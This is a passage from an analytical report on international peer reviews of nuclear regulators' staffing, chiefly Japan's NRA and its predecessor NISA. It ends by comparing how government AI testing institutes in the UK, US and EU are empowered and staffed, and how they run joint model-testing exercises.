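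Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) told reviewers that it did not have enough qualified people, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016). The NRA had to check existing reactors against stricter rules before they could restart. It needed more experts in severe accidents and extreme external events, both central to the Fukushima accident. It also needed more people for inspections, the security of radioactive sources and international work.

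Four of the mission's findings concerned competence and resources:

| Observation | Basis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The NRA does not have enough qualified staff | GSR Part 1, paragraphs 4.11 and 4.13 | Recommendation: evaluate competence, carry out the training programmes, rotate staff internally, and work more with universities and research organizations |
| The NRA may not be attractive enough to recruit and keep staff | GSR Part 1, Requirement 11, and an older Safety Guide on pay and status | Suggestion: consider a strategy that offers staff more responsibility and a clear career path |
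| Radiation protection may be getting too little attention | GSR Part 1, paragraphs 4.5 and 4.22 | Recommendation: give it higher priority and more resources |
| The NRA's organization and planning do not make the best use of its resources | GSR Part 1, paragraph 4.5 | Recommendation: evaluate the structure and develop tools to measure performance and the use of resources |

The last problem was that the NRA did not record how much time its staff spent inspecting reactors, regulating radioactive sources or reviewing safety cases. This made the other problems harder to solve because, without such records, the NRA could not test the assumptions behind a workload calculation like the one described earlier and had little basis for saying how many more people it needed.

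The NRA had written competence profiles for its posts and had begun to evaluate its inspectors against them, with reviewers and researchers to follow. But the profiles left out human and organizational factors, safety culture and management systems, which the mission team considered essential for judging an operator's safety case. An employee could therefore have matched a profile without being able to assess how a plant's managers made decisions.

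Japanese civil service practice also made it harder for staff to build expertise. General managers had to change posts every two to three years, though the rules were less strict for inspectors and researchers. In 2015, 16.6% of all staff and 7.0% of technical staff left the NRA. The reviewers still considered the technical rate high. At that rate, about half of the original technical staff would be gone after ten years.

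In both Britain and Japan, the best-known hazard attracted the most resources. ONR, which oversees Britain's nuclear power plants, paid more than HSE and SEPA. Japan's NRA had given priority to reactors, which the reviewers found understandable after Fukushima. While the reviewers were in Tokyo, the NRA's commissioners discussed whether their priorities for the coming year neglected radiation protection, and decided to return to the question when planning the year after.

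### The follow-up and the return in 2026

The 2016 mission found the NRA's inspections inflexible and too limited in their access to plants. Three months after the mission, the NRA announced that it would nearly double its inspection staff and send some inspectors to the United States for training, according to The Jakarta Post's *Japan to raise nuke safety check competency per IAEA review* (2016).

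A follow-up team that visited in January 2020 found significant progress since 2016, including stronger inspections, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The NRA had redesigned its inspection system to secure inspectors' access to nuclear facilities, according to the industry association JAIF. This change does not replace inspectors who retire. The follow-up team also recommended further measures on transport safety and on protecting workers from radiation.

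Another full mission took place from 26 January to 6 February 2026, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), and staffing was among its main subjects. One of its 24 recommendations is that the NRA develop a comprehensive human resources plan and strategy, so that it has enough qualified and competent staff in the coming years. The wording is close to that of Requirement 18 and paragraph 4.11. The reviewers also recommended that the Japanese government support the mobility of NRA staff and give the NRA more flexibility to attract, recruit and develop experienced people.

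In 2016, the reviewers only suggested that the NRA consider a strategy for attracting and keeping staff. Ten years later, they recommended one and gave the government part of the responsibility, much as the follow-up team had done in Britain.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *原子力規制委員会人事戦略の策定* (2026), a paper from September proposing a personnel strategy, contains data that help explain why. The age groups in the paper add up to 1,091 staff, of whom 505, or 46%, are at least 50 years old. The problem is more serious in inspection:

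| Field | Staff | Aged 50 or over | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of safety cases | 203 | 78 | 16 |
| Inspection | 178 | 122 | 62 |

If the 62 oldest inspection staff all left over the next five years, the NRA would need about 12 new people a year to keep inspection at its present size. That may be difficult, because only 16% of experienced applicants from 2023 to 2025, about 29 a year, wanted to work in review or inspection. Not all of them would have been suitable, and some presumably took other jobs.

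In the five fiscal years from 2021 to 2025, 283 people left the NRA, almost twice as many as in the previous five. Of those who left, 225 were 60 or older. Fewer young people leave, but the NRA describes losing staff in their thirties, whom it has already trained, as a severe blow. In a fiscal 2025 survey, fewer than half of its employees agreed that their division had the right number of people.

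The draft strategy calls for more advertising, recruitment through universities and professional societies, and more postings of young staff to offices near nuclear plants. It gives special attention to reactor physics, nuclear fuel and the earthquake resistance of equipment, where the NRA fears it could lose expertise. It also proposes to examine problems with the "no-return rule", which restricts NRA staff from moving to ministries that promote nuclear power. The rule protects the NRA's independence but may deter officials who want a varied career.

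The NRA was already planning to write a personnel strategy when the 2026 reviewers arrived. The reviewers' recommendation to the government may matter more, because the NRA cannot change civil service rules on its own.

### Growth, policy changes and very small regulators

The British and Japanese regulators were short of people when they were reviewed, but reviewers also consider future staffing needs. A team that visited China in July 2025 concluded that the regulator's staffing must keep up with the country's fast-growing nuclear industry, World Nuclear News reported. In Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*, an IAEA official praised the Chinese government's support for its regulator, including the people and money it provided.

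Such a warning makes sense because senior specialists take years to train. A country that starts several reactors every year therefore has to recruit for plants it has not yet begun to build.

Hungary's nuclear industry is growing on a smaller scale. Reviewers noted that the regulator's resources had gradually increased to match the industry, and stressed that the government had to keep providing money and people, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Belgium had long planned to close its reactors, but in 2022 the government decided to keep two of them running for another ten years. The team that visited in 2023 thought the main challenge was securing the competences and money the regulator needed as energy policy changed, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgium committed to nuclear safety, says IAEA*.

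Such a change is difficult for a regulator because, as the Ibero-American project found, overseeing decommissioning takes far fewer types of specialist than overseeing operation. A regulator might sensibly respond to a planned closure by letting its specialists in reactor operation retire without replacement, then be short of them if an election reversed the plan. Dalton reported that Belgium's government and regulator had addressed the 2023 recommendations and suggestions by March 2026.

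The IAEA, which publishes the staffing standards, also has its own regulator. It oversees radiation safety in the agency's laboratories and other operations, and has no power reactors to inspect. According to the IAEA, the reviewers found the regulator's programme well established, but told the agency to review whether the regulator had enough people and money to do its work sustainably.

The table compares these cases with Japan's 2026 mission. The third column gives the GSR Part 1 requirement that best matches each problem, which may not be the one the reviewers cited.

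| Mission | Observation | Closest requirement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Industry growing fast | 18: enough staff for the number of facilities | Increase staffing in step with the industry |
| Hungary | Resources rising with the industry | 3: government provides resources | Continued government support |
| Belgium | Energy policy changing | 3 and 18 | Identify and secure the competences and money needed |
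| IAEA's own regulator | Unclear whether resources will suffice | 18 | Review of people and money |
| Japan | No comprehensive plan for future staffing | 18, paragraph 4.11 | Human resources plan and more flexible personnel rules |

Vacancies do not always lead to criticism. Lithuania's VATESI had nine of its 64 posts (14%) empty in 2026, but its reviewers judged its resources appropriate. It had only one closed plant to oversee, so it may have needed fewer people than its approved posts suggest.

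A handful of missions cannot show how common staffing problems are among regulators. Discussions under the Convention on Nuclear Safety covered many more countries, and staffing came first among the common issues. But those discussions relied on governments' descriptions of their own difficulties and concerned industry as well as regulators.

### Why posts stay empty

The same few causes recur in countries with very different nuclear programmes. Regulators can do something about most of them, but seldom enough.

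| Cause | Examples | What the regulator can do | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pay | HSE, SEPA | Argue for higher salaries, offer better careers | Government approval of pay |
| Retirement | NRA | Recruit early, train successors, record knowledge | Enough posts for old and new staff to overlap |
| Too few specialists in the country | UK radiation regulators | Offer internships, retrain people from other fields | More university places and research funding |
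| New duties without new money | Some UK regulators | Concentrate on the greatest risks | A budget that matches the duties |
| Civil service rules | NRA | Use any exceptions for technical staff | Changes to the rules |
| Growth or changes in energy policy | China, Hungary, Belgium | Plan for several possible futures | Early decisions and stable funding |

Funding more posts does not help a regulator that cannot offer high enough salaries to fill them. HSE had funding for nine specialists but could not spend it because it was not allowed to offer salaries that would attract them. In such a case, a finance ministry could truthfully say it had granted everything the regulator asked for in its staffing plan. A reviewer would have to compare the regulator's salaries with those of competing employers to see why the posts were empty.

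Higher pay at one regulator may also move the shortage to another, because specialists who change regulators leave vacancies behind. HSE was losing people to ONR, and SEPA to ONR and the Environment Agency, so a pay rise at HSE alone could well have worsened SEPA's shortage. In the long run a country has to train more specialists, although better pay across all its regulators might attract some from industry or abroad.

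Retirement is easier to predict than the other causes, since a regulator knows how old its staff are. The NRA could have seen years ago that many of its inspectors would reach 60 at about the same time. It would still have had to persuade younger people to apply. Ideally, it would also have employed them alongside the inspectors they would replace. A government that counts posts strictly may see that overlap as overstaffing.

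Some weaknesses were the regulators' own responsibility. SEPA could have written a human resources plan without a larger budget, and the NRA could have recorded its staff's working hours without a change in the law.

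## How reliable the reviews are and what they change

An IRRS mission can fail because the reviewers misjudge a regulator's staffing, or because they judge it correctly but nobody acts on their findings. Japan provides evidence on both. An IRRS team reviewed the country's nuclear regulator in June 2007, less than four years before the Fukushima Daiichi accident, and two official inquiries later examined the same regulator.

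### What can distort a judgement

In 2007 Japan's regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced in 2012. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), the government asked for a review of nuclear power plants only, without radiation protection. Missions to eight other countries had assessed emergency preparedness against the IAEA's requirements, but the mission to Japan had not, according to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* (2012), a chapter of the final report by the Japanese government's Investigation Committee on the Fukushima accident. IAEA experts who visited after the accident concluded that the regulator should play a more distinct role in responding to a disaster. The 2007 team might have noticed this weakness if Japan had asked it to look. The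 IAEA lists emergency preparedness in the scope of its 2016 mission to Japan.

The host also supplies most of the evidence. Its staff give most of the interviews and write the self-assessment, which has much the same weakness as the self-ratings in SARCoN. At a preparatory visit in February 2007, the reviewers wanted "sufficient contact with reality" and named the kinds of organization they should meet, including local governments and non-governmental organizations. They then agreed on a list with NISA. The final programme included other government bodies, the power companies' federation and a nuclear plant, but no local government or non-governmental organization.

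The reviewers also had little time. The mission lasted six days, and they were due to deliver their draft on the fifth. The programme included one three-hour session on NISA's personnel, while other reviewers discussed the ageing of reactors. NISA had about 350 people working on nuclear safety, and its support organization, JNES, had about 460. Missions now last about two weeks but usually cover more subjects.

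The reviewers recorded as a good practice that NISA's recruitment and training policy allowed it to "achieve and maintain high technical competence", although nobody had tested the staff. They supported this by describing whom NISA hired, how it trained them and how long they stayed. They gave no example of a safety case that NISA's staff had reviewed well or badly.

Reviewers who expect a visit to their own agency may also be reluctant to embarrass a colleague. The 2007 reviewers came from nine countries, and lists by the Investigation Committee and the IAEA (2013) show that at least seven of them hosted an IRRS team between 2008 and 2013. Reviewers have to tie each finding to the standards, which limits favours a little. Assumptions that regulators share are probably harder to correct. But few people other than regulators could tell whether a workload estimate or training plan is realistic,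 so it is hard to see who else should do the reviews.

### Whether a second team would agree

The most direct test of reliability would be to send two teams to the same regulator, without letting them confer, and see whether they found the same problems. The result would need careful interpretation because most topics in a mission lead to no criticism.

Suppose that in such a trial each team examines 20 questions about staffing and reports a problem on five of them, and that three of these problems appear on both lists. Both teams are also satisfied on 13 questions, so they agree on 16 out of 20, or 80%. Two teams that each picked five questions at random would still agree on 62.5% on average. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In this example, kappa is (80 − 62.5) / (100 − 62.5), or about 0.47. A government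 that received only one of the two reports would read about five problems, and the other team would have confirmed three of them.

Successive missions to one country are a weaker test of reliability, because the regulator changes between missions and later teams can read the earlier reports. In Japan, the missions of 2007, 2016 and 2026 all criticized how the regulator planned or used its workforce. This agreement is mild evidence that the reviews are reliable, but the teams were not fully independent. Philippe Jamet, who led the 2016 mission, had given the closing remarks in 2007 as an IAEA director.

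Two teams that relied on the same self-assessment could easily make the same mistake, so even perfect agreement between them would not prove that they were right.

### Why the number of findings is not a score

Like the Lithuanian report, the 2007 report has a warning at the front against comparing numbers of findings, which the IAEA calls "in no way a measure of the status of the regulatory body".

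Japan's reviews show why the number of recommendations shouldn't be read as a score. The 2007 team made ten recommendations and the 2026 team made 24, but this doesn't mean that Japanese regulation was better before Fukushima than it is now. The 2007 team spent six days on nuclear power plants alone, while the 2026 team spent twelve days on a full mission. Between the two missions, the IAEA revised its requirements and Japan replaced its regulator.

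The warning rules out rankings of countries and most trend statistics. If the average number of recommendations per mission fell over ten years, regulators might have improved, but governments might also have chosen narrower scopes or review teams might have become more lenient. The share of missions with a staffing recommendation would be only slightly more reliable, because reviewers sometimes record a shortage of inspectors under inspection instead of staffing.

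A ranking would probably also damage the reviews. Hosts would contest every recommendation, and reviewers would be tempted to turn some of them into suggestions. The drawback of having no ranking is that a parliament has no simple way to see whether its regulator is worse than most and has to read the findings.

### What the 2007 mission got right and wrong

NISA belonged to an energy agency inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. The reviewers nevertheless judged NISA "effectively independent" of that agency, noting that the law required the minister to put safety first in a conflict. They suggested only that legislation could make this independence clearer.

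The reviewers were more critical of staffing. The government was cutting administrative posts by 5% over five years, and they recommended that NISA write a workforce plan showing the minimum number of people it needed. They also suggested changing the practice of moving staff every two or three years, particularly for senior managers. The reviewers' five main priorities included a strategic plan for human resources.

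Two other findings look important in hindsight, but neither was among those priorities. NISA's inspectors could enter a plant at any time, but the law let them inspect, interview people and request documents only in certain periods. Outside those periods, they sometimes relied on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. The reviewers recommended that inspectors have full authority at all times. They also noted that Japan had no legal rules for accidents more severe than its plants were designed to withstand, and left precautions against them to the operators. On this issue, they only suggested that NISA continue to develop its approach.

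The table compares the mission's judgements with later ones. The Diet commission was an inquiry by Japan's parliament.

| Subject | IRRS mission, 2007 | Later judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Technical competence | Good practice | Investigation Committee: frequent transfers made expertise hard to build |
| Workforce | Plan needed; rotation a possible problem | Investigation Committee: no capacity for long-term work |
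| Independence | Effectively independent | Investigation Committee: ensured in practice; Diet commission: collusion with operators |
| Inspectors' access | Too limited | IRRS mission, 2016: still too limited |
| Severe accidents | Suggestion to continue developing the approach | Diet commission: NISA excused operators from considering a station blackout |

The reviewers identified the main staffing weaknesses but were too generous about competence. The Investigation Committee found that NISA was so busy responding to accidents and scandals that it could not assign enough people to long-term tasks. For example, an official study group on using risk information in regulation suspended its work from November 2006 to September 2010. The 2007 reviewers arrived during this gap and recorded the preparations for using risk information as a good practice. The policies, computer models and data collection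 they praised did exist, but they either did not learn of the suspension or did not think it worth mentioning.

The two inquiries disagreed about NISA's independence. The Investigation Committee thought NISA was independent in practice because the Nuclear Safety Commission checked its work. The IRRS team held a similar view. But the Diet commission found that NISA asked operators about their intentions before introducing new rules, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. NISA had told operators they did not need to consider a station blackout, in which a plant loses its alternating current supply, and had then asked them to write the justification. A long loss of power was a fundamental part of the Fukushima accident.

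The 2007 reviewers had almost the opposite impression. They thought NISA tended to overrule operators instead of listening to them, and suggested that it build more trust. Perhaps both descriptions were accurate because NISA was overbearing about details but deferential about expensive safety measures. The advice to build trust also reflects a view that many regulators share. The leader of a later IRRS team told the NRA that frequent communication with operators "does not compromise regulatory independence", the IAEA reported.

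The Diet commission obtained its evidence by using a legal power to demand information, after NISA failed to answer several requests. An IRRS team has no such power. It can find problems the host knows about and is willing to discuss, such as job rotation or the limits on inspectors, but it is much less likely to find something the host wants to hide.

After NISA was abolished, the IAEA repeated that the 2007 team had commended Japan for updating its legal framework, in *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, an annex to its report on the accident. In 2016 another team praised the NRA's independence (World Nuclear News, *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator*, 2016). This judgement has a better basis because the NRA, unlike NISA, is not part of the ministry that promotes nuclear power, but the earlier praise is a reason to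 look for the evidence behind the later praise.

### The follow-up that Japan postponed

In July 2007, a few weeks after the reviewers left, an earthquake struck the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, where they had watched an inspection. Checking how well reactors could withstand earthquakes then took up much of NISA's time. On 7 August 2009 NISA invited a follow-up mission for February 2010. Officials later told the Investigation Committee that NISA was poorly prepared on the points in the report at the preparatory meeting in September 2009.

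On 25 November, NISA asked the IAEA to postpone the visit. NISA was in the middle of a broader review of nuclear regulation and expected more work on earthquake safety and on restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. The officials said NISA had wanted to be confident it could respond to the earlier findings before sending another invitation. They had expected to settle most of the issues within two or three years. NISA still had not renewed the invitation when the tsunami hit Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011. Spain, which hosted its mission a year after Japan, had scheduled its follow-up for January 2011.

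NISA's lack of capacity therefore helped delay a follow-up visit that could have drawn attention to the shortage. Other overstretched regulators may have the same difficulty, since a follow-up takes up the time of the staff they can least spare.

An article published by the Atomic Energy Society of Japan criticized the 2007 mission's limited scope and the lack of a follow-up. It contrasted Japan with Sweden, where the regulator had not reviewed a problem at the Barsebäck plant thoroughly enough. Its director then asked outsiders to examine the regulator's ability to review safety, and acted on their advice. The Investigation Committee's dates show that NISA applied for a follow-up and then withdrew, although the article says Japan had not applied.

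A visit in February 2010 might not have changed anything at Fukushima. The operator would have had about a year to act, and the reviewers would have examined NISA rather than the plant's tsunami defences. They would probably have found that inspectors still lacked full access. Claims Journal (2016) reported that the next IRRS team, in 2016, criticized the inspection rules again, and that a Japanese regulator who had assisted the team said Japan had never acted on the 2007 finding.

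### Whether findings lead to better staffing

Japan received similar advice about inspection twice. It left the rules unchanged for nine years after the 2007 mission. Soon after the 2016 mission, the NRA announced that it would hire more inspectors, and it later redesigned the system. The main differences the second time were the Fukushima accident and the new regulator. This suggests that a mission has much more effect on a regulator that already wants to change, because it provides a date and outside support.

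The NRA's announcement is a fairly clear example of a staff increase linked to a mission, but the NRA had told the reviewers that it lacked qualified people, so it might have asked for more inspectors anyway. Smaller changes are easier to trace to a review. A regulator can write a manual because of one recommendation, but its staff numbers also depend on the budget, pay, elections and the labour market. Japan's Cabinet Office, for instance, mentioned the IRRS in connection with an NRA manual on responding to accidents during the transport of nuclear fuel.

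Repeat findings are better evidence, at least of failure. The 2007 team asked Japan's regulator for a workforce plan, and the 2026 team asked its successor for a comprehensive human resources plan. The 2007 reviewers also wanted Japan to clarify how NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission divided their work, and IAEA experts raised the same issue after the 2011 accident. However, the reviewers' expectations may have risen in the meantime, so a repeat finding does not always mean that nobody acted.

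Closure rates, such as the UK's 19 out of 24, look more encouraging, but SEPA's case shows that reviewers may close a recommendation while the shortage continues. The rates also leave out countries that have not invited the reviewers back. Suppose ten countries each receive ten recommendations. Eight carry out 80% of theirs and host a follow-up, while the other two carry out 10% and keep postponing. The published closure rate would be 80%, but the rate for all ten countries would be 66%. Japan's NISA, for example, postponed its follow-up partly because it had made so little progress.

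A peer review of the Tokyo Electric Power Company, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, is another reason for caution. In 2008 the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members review one another, found that the company's headquarters had no clear policy on safety culture and that staff did not share an understanding of it. The company adopted seven principles, distributed a booklet about them and ran training. In October 2010, five months before the accident, a follow-up team gave the company's work on safety culture the top grade, which is for problems that a company has solved or will soon solve. This was not an IAEA review, and it covered an operator rather than a regulator, but its follow-up teams faced a similar difficulty because they could check whether a booklet existed much more easily than whether people behaved differently.

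Publication has a limited effect too. NISA posted the 2007 report and a draft translation on its website, but inspectors still did not get the access the reviewers had recommended. A published report gives journalists and opposition politicians something to cite, but this helps only if they cite it. Even if every country published its reports, that would not show that the missions improved staffing.

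A stronger test would compare regulators that have hosted a mission with similar ones still waiting for theirs. It would measure results, such as vacant posts or overdue inspections, instead of closed findings. With invented figures, the outcome might look like this:

| Group | Posts vacant at the start | Posts vacant five years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted a mission | 20% | 12% | −8 points |
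| Still waiting | 20% | 14% | −6 points |

The regulators that hosted a mission could claim an eight-percentage-point improvement, but the missions would account for only about two points. The first measurement would have to come before the self-assessment, because a regulator may start filling posts as soon as it knows reviewers are coming.

The EU would be a reasonable place to try this. Its members must invite a review at least every ten years, so the timing depends less on which governments are keen to improve. But the EU has few members, so a difference of two points could easily be chance.

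Independent research on the IAEA also started late. In *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog*, Findlay (2012) described his work as the first independent academic study of the agency, which was then 55 years old.

### Voluntary or mandatory reviews

The accident prompted calls for reviews that governments could not refuse. In June 2011 Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, proposed that international experts review about one nuclear power plant in ten, chosen at random, over three years. That September, member states endorsed an action plan that strongly encouraged them to host reviews but did not require it. Amano's proposal mainly concerned plants, but reviews of regulators were also strongly encouraged and voluntary under the plan.

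Governments turned to publicity and peer pressure instead. According to the IAEA's summary of a conference of regulators held in Ottawa in April 2013, participants wanted countries to publish the results of their reviews, commit to an open action plan and host a follow-up. They also wanted regulators to put more pressure on one another at meetings of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The parties to the convention had already agreed that national reports should include information on hosting IRRS missions, but only "where appropriate".

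The main argument for voluntary reviews is that they make hosts more candid. In 2007 the reviewers praised the openness of NISA's staff, and they learned about the limits on inspectors and the frequent transfers. A regulator that has to accept a review might have its lawyers check every answer. But mandatory reviews would reach governments that would never invite one, which may well include those with the weakest regulators.

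The EU's experience suggests that regulators can be open with reviewers even when reviews are mandatory. EU members have to host them, yet Lithuania's regulators opened their files and let foreign experts accompany their inspectors. The EU does not punish a country for receiving many recommendations, which probably helps. A regulator has much less reason to hide a staff shortage if the only consequence is a public recommendation to fix it.

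Missions can also be useful when the host does not act on the review, because a reviewer who sees a good training programme abroad can introduce it at home. Regulators that are short of staff benefit less from this. NISA had trouble sparing people even for IAEA meetings and sometimes sent staff from JNES instead.

A modest reform would keep the first mission voluntary but require any country that hosts one to accept a follow-up on a fixed date. Japan could not then have put off the 2010 visit simply because it was not ready. But the reviewers would still have depended on NISA for most of their evidence, so a fixed date would have done little to reveal NISA's dealings with the operators.

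## What AI institutes do and how they are staffed

Nuclear regulators can refuse a licence or close a plant, but most government bodies that test advanced AI models have no such power over the companies that build them. If the UK's AI Security Institute found that a new model was very helpful for planning a cyberattack, it could tell the developer and ministers, but it could not forbid the release. The IAEA wrote its staffing standards for bodies that license, inspect and enforce, so only parts of the standards fit an AI institute.

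### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It tests models and studies how to make them safer. In November 2026, its directors used de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) to brief the prime minister on growing risks.

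The institute changed its name in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

That year, an MP asked whether the institute would get legal powers, and a member of the House of Lords later asked the same question. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that the government announced none in its July answer, and that in October a minister repeated that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

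The institute therefore sees unreleased models only if developers agree. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at a summit the previous November, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The institute has since had early access to some of the strongest models. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that it was one of a handful of organizations to get Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

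UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff. The government has promised it an additional £120 million, which may cover several years. The announcement, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), does not give the institute's total budget.

### The United States

The US counterpart started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the present administration's term for AI in general. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce.

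According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's main task is to evaluate AI capabilities that may threaten national security, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other vulnerabilities. It is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so its staff serve a commercial interest as well as a scientific one.

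The center tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that include evaluations before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The US government can stop a release by other means. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable, as Lawfare reported that October.

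The think tank IFP put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and judged it too small for the center's tasks. NIST's description of the center gives neither a budget nor a staff count.

Outsiders may also see little of that work. Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two senior White House officials in June about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. NIST does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released ten days before the letter. If CAISI published only its results on foreign models, nobody outside government could check how well it tests American ones.

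### The European Union and other countries

The EU AI Office comes closest to a regulator. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act of 2024. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. Developers do not need a licence to release a general-purpose model, so the AI Office makes no decision comparable to a nuclear regulator's on whether an operator may load fuel.

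The table applies the five main functions of a nuclear regulator to the three bodies.

| Function | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review and assessment | Tests models if developers agree | Tests models under voluntary agreements | Can require information and access to a model |
| Authorization | None | None | None |
| Inspection | None | None | Limited to requests for information and evaluations of models |
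| Enforcement | None | None | Orders and fines, through the Commission |
| Regulations and guides | Guidance and proposed standards | Guidelines and help with voluntary standards | Guidelines and a code of practice |

All three do some form of review and assessment, so a reviewer could ask each of them whether its staff can design a sound test and interpret the result. Questions about inspectors or enforcement would make sense only for the one in Brussels.

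Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada each set up an institute in 2024 to do research and advise. Governments have mostly attached these institutes to existing organizations. Singapore's is at a university, and South Korea's is at a state electronics research institute. India announced an institute in January 2025 that works through universities and other partners. China's nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together existing research organizations and presents itself abroad as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Reviewing such a body would be awkward because the experts belong to its member organizations and may never work together on a test.

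### Recruiting from the companies they test

An AI institute needs people who have worked with the most advanced models, and a few companies employ most of them. The UK institute has hired senior staff from these companies. According to UK AISI, Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Leung became vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

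Such careers are good evidence of technical knowledge, but they create the conflict of interest that the IAEA describes for countries with a single nuclear operator. Someone who helped design a company's safety measures knows especially well where to look for weaknesses, but may be slow to recognize them. That person may also want to return to the company.

The leading AI companies can pay far more than a civil service scale normally allows. Britain's Health and Safety Executive failed to fill its radiation posts when it paid about 25% less than its competitors, and the gap for an AI researcher can be much larger, so institutes have to offer something besides pay. UK AISI's 2026 job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* promises recruits direct lines to the prime minister's office. It describes the institute as the world's largest and best-funded team in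 its field and says it operates like a startup inside government.

Secondments and fixed-term contracts can attract people who would not leave a company career permanently. But an institute that relies on these arrangements will lose staff soon after they have learned the job. Job rotation caused the same problem at Japan's nuclear regulators.

Several governments use outside experts. Australia drew on researchers from five groups for one international exercise, including the national science agency's Data61 and the company Harmony Intelligence, according to the Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*. In the United States, Scale AI became the first independent evaluator for what was then the US AI Safety Institute. The company argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own costly testing facilities, and it offered model builders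 an efficient way to get their models vetted.

An outside evaluator that also works for AI developers has the same potential conflict of interest as a nuclear consultant that also works for a reactor vendor. The IAEA would expect the government body to check the consultant's independence and to be an "intelligent customer", able to judge the consultant's work itself. An AI institute would therefore need someone who can recognize when a contractor's test wrongly shows a dangerous model to be harmless.

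Parliament has barely examined staffing in this much detail. The House of Commons committee that complained in 2024 about the UK institute's access to models also praised its "impressive and growing" team and wanted the next government to help it recruit, Research Professional News reported. The institute was six months old at the time, and even an impressive team can run a bad test. The committee's criticism about access was more specific, perhaps because MPs can more easily tell when the institute lacks access to a model than when its staff lack a skill.

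### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China are not members. According to a NIST announcement at the time, the US government hosted the first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, when the group was still called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founders wanted to align their research, testing and guidance, according to the network's *Mission Statement*.

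The members adopted the new name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and made the UK "Network Coordinator", according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. One of the members therefore coordinates the network, whereas nuclear regulators have the IAEA, which has its own staff, statute and standards. The new name omits the word "safety", and the network now presents its subject as the science of measurement.

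Members have tested AI models together in several exercises. The first three were:

| Exercise | Participants | Models | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension and knowledge in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Nine members, without the US | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Responses to harmful requests in ten languages |
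| July 2025 (published) | The same nine | Six models, all anonymized | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking tasks |

The models are old now, but the exercises are still useful evidence about the testers, because the institutes were mainly trying to find out how much results depend on how a team works.

### Three teams and one model

In the first exercise, three teams ran the same public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, and got different scores. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the teams worked from October to November 2024, met weekly and recorded their choices about settings and prompts.

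The GSM8K test consists of school mathematics problems. All three teams gave the model eight solved examples before each problem and had it write out its reasoning. The US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples. The SQuAD 2.0 test consists of questions about short texts. Some of the questions have no answer in the text, so a model that invents one loses points. The test's F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.

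| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, % correct | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

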